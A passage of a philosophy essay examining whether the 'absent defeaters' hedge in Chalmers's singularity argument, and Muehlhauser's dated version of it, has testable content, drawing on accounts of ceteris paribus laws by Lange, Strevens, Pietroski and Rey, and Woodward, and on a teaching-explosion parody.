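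Schrenk (2007), in *Can Capacities Rescue Us from Ceteris Paribus Laws?*, shows the same thing happening to Coulomb's law, which gives the electric force between two charges at a certain distance. Suppose we say instead that charges have the capacity to exert this force on each other. We then have to say when they exert it, and the obvious answer, whenever they are at that distance, gives us the unhedged law again. Defenders of capacities want to allow for cases where the capacity doesn't show itself, for example because gravity is also acting. So they have to say that charges at that distance exert the force, ceteris paribus, and Schrenk concludes that the appeal to capacities only made the hedge harder to see.

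Chalmers's definition has the same feature. Under it, a machine with the capacity to build a better machine will do so if it has enough motivation and is in reasonably favourable circumstances, and "reasonably favourable" is an open-ended qualification.

The claim would be empty if circumstances counted as favourable whenever an attempt succeeded in them. A person who can lift 200 kilograms on Earth could hold up a 1,200-kilogram car on the Moon, where things weigh about a sixth as much. On this loose reading, that person has the capacity to lift cars, and the Earth's gravity is a defeater. Any machine would likewise have the capacity to build a superintelligence, and whatever stopped it would be a defeater. Chalmers worded his definition of a defeater to avoid triviality, but the definition relies on the notion of a capacity, and a loose enough notion of capacity would make the claim trivial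 again.

Lipton argues that Hume's revenge must have a solution, because the problem affects nearly every dispositional word. "Fragile" clearly means something, even though nobody can list all the conditions in which a fragile thing breaks. He suggests that such words get their meaning partly from standard examples, partly from theory, and partly from the real kinds of thing the examples belong to. He adds that "nothing interferes" has some content of its own when it means that no other forces are operating, even if we cannot list those forces.

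This helps Chalmers with human researchers, because everybody knows examples of research groups that can do their work and of conditions that stop them. A laboratory without electricity is not in reasonably favourable circumstances, but a laboratory may be in them without having a thousand times the world's electricity. People can agree on this without a definition, much as Lange's listeners could reject a runner's excuse about the date. But nobody has examples of what a machine thirty generations after AI₁ would need, or of what would count as a reasonable supply for it. The phrase "reasonably favourable circumstances" therefore gets vaguer with each step of the induction.

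Hüttemann tries to avoid the problem by saying that a disposition shows itself fully when no other factors are present. That removes the need to say what counts as interference, but it does not work for Chalmers's clause. A body with nothing acting on it still moves in a straight line, whereas a machine with no power, materials or money builds nothing. Some of Chalmers's defeaters are absences, such as a lack of energy or motivation, so his clause requires certain things to be present, and we need to know how much of them counts as "reasonably favourable".

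Cartwright holds a similar view of laws in general. In *Where do laws of nature come from?* she argues that regularities hold only while a "nomological machine", a "fixed (enough) arrangement" of components, operates successfully. A well-supplied research laboratory could be such a machine. Her "enough" leaves open the same question as Chalmers's "reasonably".

### Shortages that could count either way

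In the same footnote, Chalmers admits that there is a "blurry line" between circumstances that stop a system from using a capacity and circumstances that mean it never had the capacity. He says that resource limitations could fall on either side, and that this will not matter much for his purposes. He is right that it makes little difference to whether superintelligence arrives, since a shortage stops the machines either way, but it does affect what the hedged claim rules out. A future in which a shortage stops the machines is compatible with the claim if the shortage is a defeater, but makes the claim false if the shortage means they lacked the capacity.

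If a war destroys power stations and the machines can no longer run, the shortage is a defeater on any reading. A shortage is harder to classify when it arises because each improvement takes more resources than the last.

Suppose each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last but takes twice as much energy to build. The 49th generation needs about 281 trillion times as much energy as the first. If the world can raise its energy supply a millionfold, the 20th generation is the last it can build, and intelligence stops at 6.7 times the starting level.

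This future can be described in two ways. On the first description, the machines could have continued with more energy, so a resource limitation stopped them and the hedged claim is not refuted. On the second, further improvement required more energy than any reasonable supply could provide, so the machines lacked the capacity to continue and the claim is false. Chalmers's list of defeaters includes resource limitations, which supports the first description, but the word "reasonably" in his footnote supports the second. His expectation that energy supplies will last is a reason to think this future unlikely, but it does not settle how to classify it.

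Pietroski and Rey would require independent evidence of the shortage, and anyone could get it by measuring the energy supply. But that evidence would not settle whether a supply a million times today's, and still too small, counts as unfavourable circumstances.

Motivation raises the same problem. Suppose the machines could build the 21st generation, but only by giving up everything else they value for a 10 percent gain, and they decide against it. This looks like disinclination, one of Chalmers's own examples of a defeater, but they decline because the returns have become so poor. An economist would call this diminishing returns, which Chalmers treats as a structural obstacle, not a defeater.

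The vagueness affects some futures and not others:

| Why superintelligence never arrives | Is the hedged claim false? |
|---|---|
| War, or a lasting ban on AI research | No |
| Accidental loss of power supplies | No |
| Successors come to cost more than they are worth to their makers | Probably not, since this counts as disinclination |
| Each generation takes twice as much energy as the last | Depends on what supply is "reasonable" |
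| Gains halve each time, whatever the makers spend | Yes |
| There is an upper limit to intelligence just above the human level | Yes |

Even on the broadest reading of "defeater" that still leaves capacities with limits, the hedged claim rules out the last two futures. On that reading, the claim is that intelligence can rise far above the human level if people and machines have all the resources and motivation they could use. This claim has content, since somebody who believes in a low ceiling would deny it. But it is much weaker than a forecast for the next few centuries, because research often slows down well before any absolute limit, when each advance takes more resources than the one before. The futures in doubt are therefore among the more likely ways for an intelligence explosion to fizzle out.

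Chalmers could recover much of this content by saying in advance what counts as reasonable. For example, he could say that circumstances are favourable if AI research receives at least a tenth of the world's energy. Suppose it received that much for three hundred years and the machines kept trying, but progress still stopped at 6.7 times the starting level because each generation needed twice the resources of the last. The hedged claim would then be false.

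## Muehlhauser's dated version and the case for listing the defeaters

The year after Chalmers's article appeared, Luke Muehlhauser, who later directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to make its claim more definite. He was drafting a book called *Ethics and Superintelligence* and posting it in parts on the discussion site LessWrong. The second part, posted on 23 February 2011, repeated Chalmers's four-line argument and his definition of a defeater, but replaced the loose time frames with numbers. "Before long" now meant within 150 years, "soon after" within two decades, and "before too long" within two centuries.

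Under Muehlhauser's version, AI should exist by 2161 and superintelligence by 2211, counting from 2011. If nothing interferes and superintelligence arrives in 2300, his version would be false, but Chalmers's might still be true, since "within centuries" sets no exact deadline.

The dates also make the individual premises easier to refute. If AI arrived in 2060 and AI+ in 2090, with no defeaters in between, the extension premise would be false, because it allows only 20 years. The conclusion could still come true if superintelligence followed by 2211.

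One reader asked where the 150 and 200 years came from, and whether they were "just long enough to sound conservative". A dated prediction can turn out false even if there was no good reason for choosing the date, but nobody who read the draft in 2011 is likely to live to see even the earliest of these deadlines for AI.

Dates do nothing about the hedge. Anyone judging the forecast in 2211 would still have to know which failures to excuse.

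### What Muehlhauser listed

Muehlhauser had at first named only one exception. In the first part of the *Book Draft*, ten days earlier, he wrote that the singularity was likely within 200 years unless a worldwide catastrophe drastically impeded scientific progress. A peaceful worldwide ban on AI research until 2211 would count against that claim, because a ban is not a catastrophe. One reader of the *Book Draft* asked "are there really no other scenarios?" and advised him to avoid such "unnecessary vulnerability". That advice would help him avoid being wrong, but the claim has content because outcomes like the ban would count against it.

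The second part has a longer hedge. Muehlhauser writes that defeaters "include" disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and he describes each of them. His disasters are supervolcano eruptions, asteroid impacts, cosmic rays, climate change, pandemics, nuclear war, biological warfare and an explosion of nanotechnology, "and so on". He refers readers to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, for the risks of these and other disasters. When a reader called the subject a distraction, Muehlhauser agreed and said that this was why he had left the subject to that book.

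To illustrate active prevention, Muehlhauser cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had argued against developing artificial agents because the early ones would be badly made and might suffer in ways nobody could predict. Muehlhauser found it hard to say how likely prevention was, but noted that humanity had failed to stop building ever more powerful nuclear weapons. He thought a long-term disinclination to build AI was unlikely, because people are curious and human-level AI could give its creators great power.

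Muehlhauser's list of defeaters, like Chalmers's, is open-ended. It contains "include" and "and so on", and what counts as a defeater still depends on the definition he took from Chalmers. An editor could close the list by deleting those words, but the result would differ from Chalmers's claim in at least two ways.

Chalmers counts resource limitations among the defeaters, while Muehlhauser does not mention them. If a gradual energy shortage stopped the machines without a disaster, the closed version would be false. Muehlhauser also describes disinclination and prevention only as obstacles to human-level AI, whereas Chalmers allows for AI+ systems that do not want successors or that stop others from building them. If such systems existed in 2100 but all refused to build anything more intelligent, that would refute the closed version but not Chalmers's.

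Muehlhauser probably did not intend either difference. He promised to return to the defeaters later in the book but never did, and he eventually told a reader that Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence* was far superior.

### Hedges that physicists can close

Earman and colleagues' argument about testing gives a reason to insist on a written condition. Suppose the hypothesis is that, ceteris paribus, all Fs are Gs, and a scientist finds an F. She can't predict that it is a G, because other things may not be equal, and the hypothesis includes no estimate of how often they aren't. She must also assume that other things are equal in this case. If she can check that assumption, she can replace the hedge with the checkable condition and have a law without a hedge. If she can't, her test depends on something untestable.

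The argument also applies to forecasts, though Earman and colleagues do not discuss them. If there is no superintelligence in 2211, anyone checking the claim has to find out whether there were defeaters. If there is a general method for finding out, Muehlhauser could have included it in the claim in 2011.

The hedge on the heated metal bar was unnecessary, since physicists already had a condition to replace it. Earman and colleagues also set aside cases in which scientists do not yet know the condition, since further research may reveal it. They are interested in hedges that nobody could ever spell out because the interfering factors form an indefinitely large set, and they find no convincing example in physics. They think the list of things that could disturb the bar looks endless only in a language that "purposely avoids terminology from physics".

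Hempel's proviso about the planets, which Earman and Roberts quote at length, shows how to close such a list. An astronomer who relies on it has to exclude electric, magnetic and frictional forces and radiation pressure. Hempel added "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences" and wondered whether the language of celestial mechanics, or even of all physics, could express such a condition.

He concluded that it could. In Newton's second law, F = ma, F is the total force on a body, from whatever source. For two bodies, the proviso can therefore be a single equation, which states that the total force on each equals the gravitational force from the other. For a planet of mass m at distance r from a star of mass M, with G the gravitational constant:

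F = GMm/r², and therefore a = F/m = GM/r².

An angel who pushed the planet would add to the total force and make the equation false. The astronomer does not need a theory of angels, because in Newton's theory a body's acceleration can change only if the total force on it changes.

The equation is also more accurate than a list. If a magnetic force and a frictional force on the planet cancelled out, a list that excluded both would rule out a correct prediction, while the equation would still be true. Earman and colleagues point out that in practice the other forces only have to be small enough to allow the accuracy the astronomer wants, and she can use the theory to work out how small that is.

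Hempel's condition works for three reasons. Every interference acts through a single quantity, force. The law of gravitation gives the force when nothing interferes. And astronomers can learn about other forces independently of the planet's motion, by looking for the bodies, charges and gases that would exert them. Without such independent evidence, the only sign of interference would be a failed prediction, and with the proviso attached, no observed motion could count against the prediction.

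### A closing condition for AI research

Chalmers's argument has an equation of the same form, although he does not use it to close his hedge. In terms of his ability G and the limit G′ on how much of it a system can give its successor, every machine builds the best successor it can if, for every generation n:

G(AIₙ₊₁) = G′(AIₙ).

A war, an asteroid, a ban or an angel would each make the left side fall short of the right. This defines "absent defeaters" at least as completely as Hempel's proviso does.

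But no known law lets us calculate G′ from facts about a machine, as the law of gravitation lets an astronomer calculate GMm/r² from two masses and a distance. The only candidate is the proportionality thesis, and using it for this purpose would make the claim empty. In the world where the gains halve, the best machine AI₁ can build scores 1.155, but under the thesis AI₁'s capacity is at least 1.21. Anyone who calculated G′ from the thesis would conclude that something had kept AI₁ from reaching its capacity, so every failure of the thesis would look like the work of a defeater.

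Strevens suggests another way to make a hedge definite, which is to rule out endless possible interferences by specifying "not what might go wrong, but what must go right". AI research needs researchers (human or machine), computers and energy. A supervolcano, a pandemic, a war or a general loss of interest would stop it mainly by cutting off one of these, so a single condition on inputs could replace most of Muehlhauser's list. For example, he could have required that in every year until 2211, at least 50,000 full-time researchers, or machines that do the same work, are trying to make AI systems more intelligent, with at least as much computing power as researchers had in 2011.

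Historians could check this from records without knowing whether superintelligence had arrived, and it would settle some of the cases that the phrase "reasonably favourable circumstances" leaves open. If 50,000 researchers worked for two centuries and the gains still dwindled, the claim would be false.

The condition leaves gaps. A government might fund 50,000 researchers and forbid the one method that works, or a group of AI+ systems might secretly sabotage the others' experiments. In both cases active prevention stops the research while the inputs stay the same, so Muehlhauser would need further exceptions. Under Newton's theory, nothing can disturb a planet without changing the total force on it, but we have no similar theory for research and its inputs. Still, these are a few odd futures, and a forecaster could accept the small risk of being wrong because of them.

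### Hedges with content but no list

Lange thinks the demand for a written list is a mistake. His example is the generalization that a man was a commissioned officer in the eighteenth-century British navy only if he was an aristocrat, unless he was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had distinguished himself by great gallantry as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". An officer who was a butcher's son with no patron, no forged papers and no record of bravery would be a counterexample. A man who received his commission through a clerk's mistake would not, because the mistake is enough like fraud to excuse the case even though it isn't listed.

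Listeners can reject a runner's bad excuse because they share an understanding of which factors count. Lange also requires that people can apply this understanding without first finding out whether the generalization is true of the case at hand. For example, a historian has to be able to classify the clerk's mistake before she knows whether the man was an aristocrat.

Lange also denies that technical terms make a hedge more explicit. According to the chemists' law of definite proportions, a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception, because chromium atoms randomly take the place of some aluminium atoms. Polyoxyethylene is another, because it is a chain molecule of no fixed length. A chemist could add "unless the compound is like ruby or polyoxyethylene or something like that" or "unless it is a network solid or a polymer". But a network solid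 is something like ruby in certain respects, so Lange thinks the technical term gets its content in the same way as "like ruby" does.

The technical version can also give a worse result. DNA comes in separate molecules, so it is not a network solid, and Lange argues that it is not strictly a polymer either, because its repeated units are not all the same. Its proportions vary for much the same reasons as those of ruby and polyoxyethylene, so the open-ended hedge covers it, but under the closed hedge DNA is a counterexample.

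Earman and Roberts worried that scientists could quietly change what counts as interference. Lange replies that an explicit hedge does not prevent this. Chemists could unanimously and wrongly insist that DNA had always been a polymer in the original sense. The safeguard is that somebody can give good reasons against their claim, and the same kind of reason is available when the hedge is open-ended.

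Muehlhauser's "and so on" is a hedge of this sort. The disasters he lists would all damage science worldwide, and none of them has anything to do with how hard it is to build AI. A solar storm that destroyed power grids everywhere would clearly belong on the list. It is less clear whether a slow fall in the world's population that left too few researchers would belong, though climate change is slow too. If AI turned out to need four hundred years of trial and error, nobody could reasonably call that a disaster. Readers in 2011 could make these judgements without knowing how the next two centuries would go, so the word "disasters" passes Lange's test fairly well.

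A list can also be useful without being complete. The discoverers of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, did not know that the size of the molecules or the shape of the container causes small deviations from it. Lange thinks they did not need to. A hedge has to cover only the factors that are common enough, and have large enough effects, to matter for the purpose at hand. Muehlhauser could leave out a nearby supernova, which is too unlikely to affect anybody's plans, and perhaps the cosmic rays he lists.

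Strevens goes further, arguing that a hedge can have a precise content that none of its users could write down. This is because scientists who propose a hedged generalization usually have a particular causal mechanism in mind, which he calls the target mechanism, even if they know little about it. "Ceteris paribus, Fs are G" then means that when conditions O hold, F brings about G through mechanism M. O includes everything M needs to work, and the absence of anything that would interfere with M or undo its effect. What O includes depends on the facts about M, whether or not anyone knows them.

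In one of his examples, biologists find a population of grey ravens and conclude that ravens are not always black. Decades later they discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked the birds' normal plumage. They would now say the grey ravens had never been counterexamples, because the generalization was always about ravens' natural colouring. The hedge does not make the generalization trivially true, since ravens could have turned out to be naturally grey.

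Strevens does not discuss superintelligence, but applying his account to "absent defeaters" requires a target mechanism, and it is hard to say what that would be. The astronomer Henrietta Leavitt found a relation between the brightness of certain stars and how quickly they vary. She did not know why they varied, but she could point to a group of them and refer to whatever mechanism was at work there. Nobody can point to a group of intelligence explosions, so Chalmers would have to pick out the mechanism by describing it, as economists do when they claim that printing money causes inflation. His description would be a series of machines, each of which designs a better one.

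The choice of target matters, as Strevens shows with another economic claim. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. In the 1970s both rose. A mechanism does connect them in the way the economists believed, but only while people's expectations of inflation stay constant. Somebody could therefore try to save the claim by saying that the hedge had always excluded changes in expectations. Strevens rejects this defense and counts the claim as false, because the economists meant to describe the mechanisms driving real Western economies, where expectations changed easily.

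A defender of Chalmers could make the same move. There may well be a possible mechanism by which machines improve one another up to superintelligence if returns stay steady. If the hedged claim were about that mechanism, diminishing returns would be the failure of a required condition, and the hedge would cover them. But Chalmers classifies diminishing returns as a structural obstacle, so his claim has to be about AI research as it will actually be, and it is false if returns there diminish too quickly.

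Strevens's account doesn't settle the harder cases. He sees no need to distinguish between a mechanism's own features and the conditions in which it works, because both function in exactly the same way in a hypothesis. But Chalmers needs that distinction to decide whether a shortage caused by doubling energy costs is a defeater or makes the claim false.

There may also be no single mechanism to find. Victorian doctors diagnosed "hysteria" in women whose symptoms had many unrelated causes. Strevens thinks that a hypothesis such as "hysteria causes insomnia" therefore has no target and is defective in meaning rather than false. If machines improve through a dozen unrelated methods, each with its own needs, "absent defeaters" may have a similar defect.

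Lange and Strevens show that a hedge can have content without a list. But the biologists in the raven example can test whether the pollutant explains the colour by studying ravens in unpolluted places. Somebody who discovers in 2211 that an unlisted factor held back AI research can't observe the same two centuries without it. She may be able to test the explanation by removing the factor and waiting, but the result would come after the deadline. A forecast of one event therefore gains more from listing its defeaters in advance than a law about ravens does.

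### The price of a longer list

A longer list of defeaters makes the hedged claim more likely to be true and less informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence has a probability of 0.54 of arriving by 2211, and that it never arrives in a future that contains a defeater. The remaining 0.46 consists of 0.15 for worldwide catastrophes, 0.25 for bans and loss of interest, 0.05 for futures in which each generation of machines becomes too expensive, and 0.01 for a low ceiling on intelligence.

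| What counts as a defeater | Probability that no defeater occurs | Probability of superintelligence if none occurs | Probability that the claim is refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no hedge) | 1.00 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Catastrophes | 0.85 | 64% | 0.31 |
| Catastrophes, bans, loss of interest | 0.60 | 90% | 0.06 |
| All of these and rising costs | 0.55 | 98% | 0.01 |
| Every cause of failure | 0.54 | 100% | 0 |

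Superintelligence is equally likely in every row. Each percentage is 0.54 divided by the probability that no defeater occurs, and the probability of refutation is that same probability minus 0.54. A forecaster can go from 54% sure to 98% sure without learning anything about AI, just by counting more failures as defeaters. In the last row she is certain, and the claim is empty because nothing could refute it.

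Anyone told that superintelligence is 98% certain absent defeaters should therefore also ask how likely it is that no defeaters will occur. With these numbers that probability is 0.55, and 0.98 × 0.55 again gives about 0.54.

Some additions to the list are easier to justify than others. With only catastrophes on the list, the claim has a 0.31 probability of refutation, and 0.25 of that comes from bans and loss of interest. Adding bans makes sense, because a ban would tell us very little about whether machines can improve themselves. Adding rising costs is harder to justify, because the cost of each improvement is a large part of what people disagree about when they argue over an intelligence explosion. Adding them lowers the probability of refutation by only 0.05, but that is most of the 0.06 left after adding bans and loss of interest.

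It also matters when somebody adds a defeater to the list. If Muehlhauser had included rising costs in 2011, his readers would have known that his claim was weaker. If his supporters added them in 2211, after watching the machines stall, they would be rescuing a claim that had already failed.

### How much "disinclination" covers

Even a closed list is of little use if one of its items covers nearly everything, and "disinclination" may be that broad. Suppose that human-level AI would take 30 million researcher-years of work, and that 100,000 researchers work on it every year from 2011 to 2161. They put in 15 million researcher-years and do not succeed, although there has been no disaster or ban. It is unclear whether the world failed because of disinclination.

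Muehlhauser describes disinclination as a lack of interest in developing human-level AI. If a world keeps 100,000 people working on it for 150 years, its people do not lack interest, so on his description there was no defeater and the equivalence premise is false. Chalmers's footnote about capacities supports a different answer. He defines motivational defeaters as cases of insufficient motivation, and the people in this world could have hired 200,000 researchers but did not want to pay for them. Their motivation was insufficient, so there was a defeater and the case does not refute the premise.

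If we extend this reading far enough, disinclination covers every failure that more effort would have prevented, and the claim comes close to the one in the 98% row of the table.

The reading is too generous, because hardly anyone would call a world disinclined for refusing to put half its workers into AI research. But it is hard to say where disinclination begins between 100,000 researchers and half the workforce.

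Muehlhauser thought long-term disinclination unlikely because people are so curious and AI would be so powerful. That makes sense if he meant a lack of interest, but much less sense if he meant a refusal to spend whatever the task turns out to need, since governments and companies often abandon projects that interest them once they see the cost. A forecaster who treats disinclination as improbable should not also use the word to excuse any shortfall in effort.

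A numerical threshold would settle the matter here, as it does for inputs in general. Muehlhauser could have stipulated that the world counts as disinclined in any year when fewer than 50,000 people work on human-level AI. The world in the example always had twice that many, so under that definition its failure to produce AI by 2161 would refute his first premise.

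## The teaching explosion, a parody that tests the hedge

During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience told Chalmers that his points about designing machines might also apply to teaching people. Chalmers thought this one of the most interesting responses he had received, and in his 2012 reply he turned it into an analog, or perhaps a parody, of Good's argument. In this argument, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach still better teachers. This would lead to a "teaching explosion" whose results would far surpass those of present-day education.

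Hardly anybody expects a teaching explosion, although the reasoning for one is almost the same as Good's. Part of that reasoning works. Suppose existing teachers have trained a superteacher, whose skill comes from their training and not from talent. She is the best teacher they have trained, and she is better than they are at training teachers, so she can train somebody better than herself. That pupil can do the same if she surpasses her trainer at every teaching activity, including training teachers. But the gains may shrink each time, and then there is no explosion. Good's argument has the same gap, which Chalmers filled with the proportionality thesis.

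The parody has no hedge, and Chalmers does not add one. Suppose we do, and claim that absent defeaters, there will be a teaching explosion within centuries. Wars may close the schools, governments may stop paying for teacher training, and the best teachers may leave for better-paid work. None of this would refute the hedged parody, just as it would not refute the hedged claim about superintelligence.

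Suppose the schools stay open for three hundred years, the teachers are well paid and keen, and there is still no explosion. On Chalmers's definition of a defeater, the parody would be false, because the teachers are using all the capacities they have. But someone who takes the hedge to mean "unless something interferes" can answer that the limits of the human brain interfered. To judge that answer, we need a rule about which kinds of interference count as defeaters.

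### Pietroski and Rey's cheque

Pietroski and Rey proposed such a rule in 1995. Anyone who asserts a hedged law promises that independent factors can explain all its counterexamples, and a counterexample cannot be the only evidence for the factor that explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their comparison of a hedge to a cheque: "if the promise cannot be kept the cheque was no good to begin with".

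In simplified form, "ceteris paribus, As are Bs" is true and not empty if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are the kinds of property that can appear in laws. This excludes artificially constructed properties, and perhaps any that refer to particular places, times or objects.
2. Whenever something is A but not B, some independent factor explains why it is not B.
3. There is at least one actual case in which the law helps to explain why something is B, or in which an independent factor explains why something is not B.

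Earman and Roberts say that an "independent" factor must explain something besides the failure, and that this can be neither a logical consequence of the failure nor one of its effects. Suppose demand for bread rises, the price does not, and an economist blames a price cap. The cap also explains why inspectors visit the bakeries, so it counts as independent. It would not count if the only other thing it explained were the queues outside, because the queues are an effect of the price staying low.

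Earman and Roberts present the conditions as sufficient for a law to be true and not empty. The encyclopedia presents them as necessary too. This matters when a law fails the test, because an unexplained failure counts against the law only if the conditions are necessary. The comparison with a cheque supports the encyclopedia's version.

### Two dates that have passed

Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion have already failed, so we can test the hedge on them. Chalmers's 2010 article lists Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction of a singularity by 2021. The list gives both dates without a hedge, and both have passed. Could a supporter rescue these predictions by adding "absent defeaters"?

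Pietroski and Rey's conditions do not strictly apply, because these forecasts concern particular dates and a single planet. But the idea behind them still applies, so whoever adds the hedge has to explain each failed forecast by a defeater for which there is evidence besides the failure itself.

Between 1965 and 2000 there was no world war and no worldwide ban on AI research. A lack of money is a better candidate for a defeater, since governments in Britain and the United States cut their funding for AI in the 1970s, and anyone can check the budgets without knowing whether an ultraintelligent machine arrived. However, the cuts explain the missed prediction only if there would have been such a machine by 2000 without them. Spending on AI later recovered and grew far beyond its earlier level, and 2021 still passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against this explanation.

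For 2021, the obvious candidate is the Covid-19 pandemic, a disaster for which hospital records provide strong independent evidence. But AI laboratories kept working, and there is no good reason to think a singularity was about to happen when the pandemic began. So no defeater with independent evidence explains why either forecast failed, and both count as refuted even with the hedge. Chalmers's own claim is unaffected, because he allowed centuries.

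Slow computers are a better explanation for both misses. Engineers measured the computers' speed, and the same slowness explains why weather forecasts in the 1990s were so coarse. The explanation therefore easily meets Pietroski and Rey's standard of independence. It is not a defeater in Chalmers's sense, though, because the researchers did not yet have the capacity. A supporter who had written "unless something interferes" could use slow computers as an excuse, but so could somebody who had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 1970.

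### Spheres, particles and kangaroos

Critics of Pietroski and Rey think their test accepts almost anything. Earman and Roberts's example is the supposed law that, ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A glass marble does not conduct electricity because of its molecular structure, which also explains some of its thermodynamic properties, such as how it behaves when heated. Other spheres that do not conduct have similar explanations, so the law passes the test.

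Being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity, and the same reasoning would work for cubes or red things. The test requires only that something explain each failure. Earman and Roberts conclude that Pietroski and Rey must also require A to be relevant to B. They do not see how to add this condition without circularity, because they think we understand this sort of relevance only through our notion of a law.

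The encyclopedia describes a similar example by Woodward, the claim that all charged particles accelerate at *n* metres per second squared. If a particle accelerates at some other rate, its mass and the forces on it explain why. The claim therefore passes whether *n* is 10 or 11, though no particle can accelerate at both rates at once. The excuse about slow computers has the same defect, since it would protect a forecast for 1970 as well as one for 1980.

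Schurz's example is the claim that if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo. Most people who look to the right don't see one, but where the kangaroos are explains this and many other facts.

Schurz also proved a general result. On Pietroski and Rey's account, "ceteris paribus, As are Bs" amounts to the claim that in every case of A there is some further condition C that settles whether B occurs:

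(A ∧ C) → B, or (A ∧ C) → ¬B.

C must be true of the case, and there must be independent evidence for it. A therefore contributes nothing. The law means only that whenever something is A, there is an identifiable cause of its being B or not being B.

Schurz calls such laws "almost vacuous" rather than vacuous because they do rule out B occurring or failing to occur by chance. Ruling this out is also a fault, because some sensible hedged claims are about random processes. Suppose a weakly radioactive sample makes a counter click in nearly every minute. "Ceteris paribus, the counter clicks at least once a minute" seems reasonable. But in the occasional silent minute, nothing explains why no atom decayed, so the claim fails the test, even though a law about spheres and electricity passes it.

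Woodward is harsher than Schurz. In *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law* (2002), he says the major proposals for analysing these laws are "complete failures" on their own terms.

### How the parody passes

Schurz's result suggests that the parody should pass too. To check this, we first restate it as a general law. Let A stand for "this teacher trains another teacher as well as she can" and B for "the pupil becomes a 10 percent better teacher than her trainer". If A always led to B, the gains would compound like those of machines that improve by a steady 10 percent, producing a teaching explosion. The supposed law is that, ceteris paribus, As are Bs.

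1. Training and teaching skill are ordinary properties, of the sort that education researchers study, and the law names no place, date or person. It meets the first condition.
2. Consider a trainer whose pupil ends up no better than she is. A supporter of the law blames the limits of the human brain. Psychologists have evidence for such limits that does not come from teacher training. For example, few people can repeat a twenty-digit number after hearing it once. Their inability to do this is neither a logical consequence of the pupil's failure nor an effect of it, so the explanation is independent. In other cases, the pupil may simply have been ill or bored, and there will be independent evidence of that too.
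3. The pupil in step 2 also satisfies the third condition, because an independently explained failure is enough.

The last step means that the law could meet Pietroski and Rey's conditions even if no teacher had ever trained a better one. The conditions require an explanation for each failure, but they do not require any successes. Since every pupil has a human brain, the same excuse would be available in every generation.

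The original argument passes the test in the same way. If a line of machines stopped improving, something would explain it, perhaps the cost of energy or the difficulty of the next design, and there would very likely be other evidence for that factor. Both arguments would therefore pass whatever happened in the future. Chalmers's definition does better here because it does not count a lack of capacity as a defeater.

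### Changing one factor to see whether the other changes

Woodward and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock offer an account that supplies the missing relevance. They hold that a generalization can explain without being a law, but only if it gives the right answer about how one thing would change if somebody changed another. For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers held that every successful explanation appeals to a law, as Woodward and Hitchcock (2003) describe in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*.

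Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the height of a plant as an example:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Y is the plant's height, X₁ is the amount of water it receives, X₂ is the amount of fertilizer, and U is unknown influences. The coefficients a₁ and a₂ are fixed. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, three more litres should make the plant about 6 centimetres taller. If the plant does grow that much when a gardener adds the water, the equation is "invariant" under this change and explains something about the plant, even if it fails for many other plants.

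The gardener's action has to be an "intervention", meaning that it affects the plant's height only through the water. Using a high-pressure hose would not qualify, because the jet also affects the height by damaging the plant. Controlled experiments are designed to come close to this ideal.

The law about spheres fails this test because changing an object's shape doesn't change whether it conducts electricity. A glass ball still doesn't conduct after it is recast as a cube, and a copper cube still conducts after it is recast as a ball. The claim about charged particles fails too. If a physicist doubles a particle's charge in an electric field and keeps everything else the same, its acceleration doubles, but according to the claim it should stay at *n*.

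This test doesn't require a complete list of exceptions. Woodward (2000) uses the example of a spring whose restoring force is proportional to how far it is stretched. The relationship breaks down if the spring is stretched too far, gets too hot or is cut with shears. Woodward thinks people write "other things are equal" because they have no informative way to describe everything that could disturb the spring. The relationship still explains the spring's behaviour within the range where it holds. Invariance comes in degrees, and Woodward thinks even the basic laws of physics differ from the spring rule only in how widely and reliably they hold.

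The encyclopedia's definition sets a low minimum standard, since a relationship needs to hold for only two values of X, at least one of which somebody could bring about by an intervention. Lange argues that the account fails to separate laws from accidents. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest a stricter requirement, that the relationship hold for every value in some neighbourhood of the actual one. Without it, a wildly fluctuating function could pass by occasionally hitting the right value. Even the stricter requirement is much weaker than what an explosion needs.

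### Teaching skill and design ability

In the teaching case, let X be a trainer's teaching skill and Y the skill her pupil eventually reaches. Researchers could send a random selection of trainers on a good course and later compare their pupils with those of the other trainers. They would have to watch for something like the high-pressure hose, because the course might make the trainers more enthusiastic without making them more skilled. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia, a new teaching method can do better in an experiment merely because its novelty motivates the teachers.

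Better trainers probably would produce somewhat better teachers, but Chalmers thinks this may not be enough for an explosion. One teacher can be 10 percent better than another without being able to make her pupils 10 percent better than the other's. He thinks pupils arguably don't improve in proportion to their teacher's ability even in ordinary cases, and that with extraordinary teachers the brain's capacity limits may make diminishing returns inevitable. He also questions whether the explosion could start, because it is not obvious that any simple extension of ordinary teacher training would produce a superteacher.

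A relationship can be invariant and still produce no explosion, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an ordinary teacher scores 100, and that a pupil's score is always 70 plus 0.3 times her trainer's. If a course raises a trainer's score by 10 points, her pupil's score rises by 3, and an experiment could confirm this regular relationship. Let the machines again gain 10 percent each time, and let both lines start at 110.

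| Generation | Teachers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 110 | 110 |
| 1 | 103 | 121 |
| 2 | 100.9 | 133.1 |
| 3 | 100.3 | 146.4 |
| 4 | 100.1 | 161.1 |

After four generations, the exceptional teacher's advantage has almost disappeared. An explosion therefore needs the effect of X on Y to be regular, and also large enough over a long enough range for the gains to keep accumulating.

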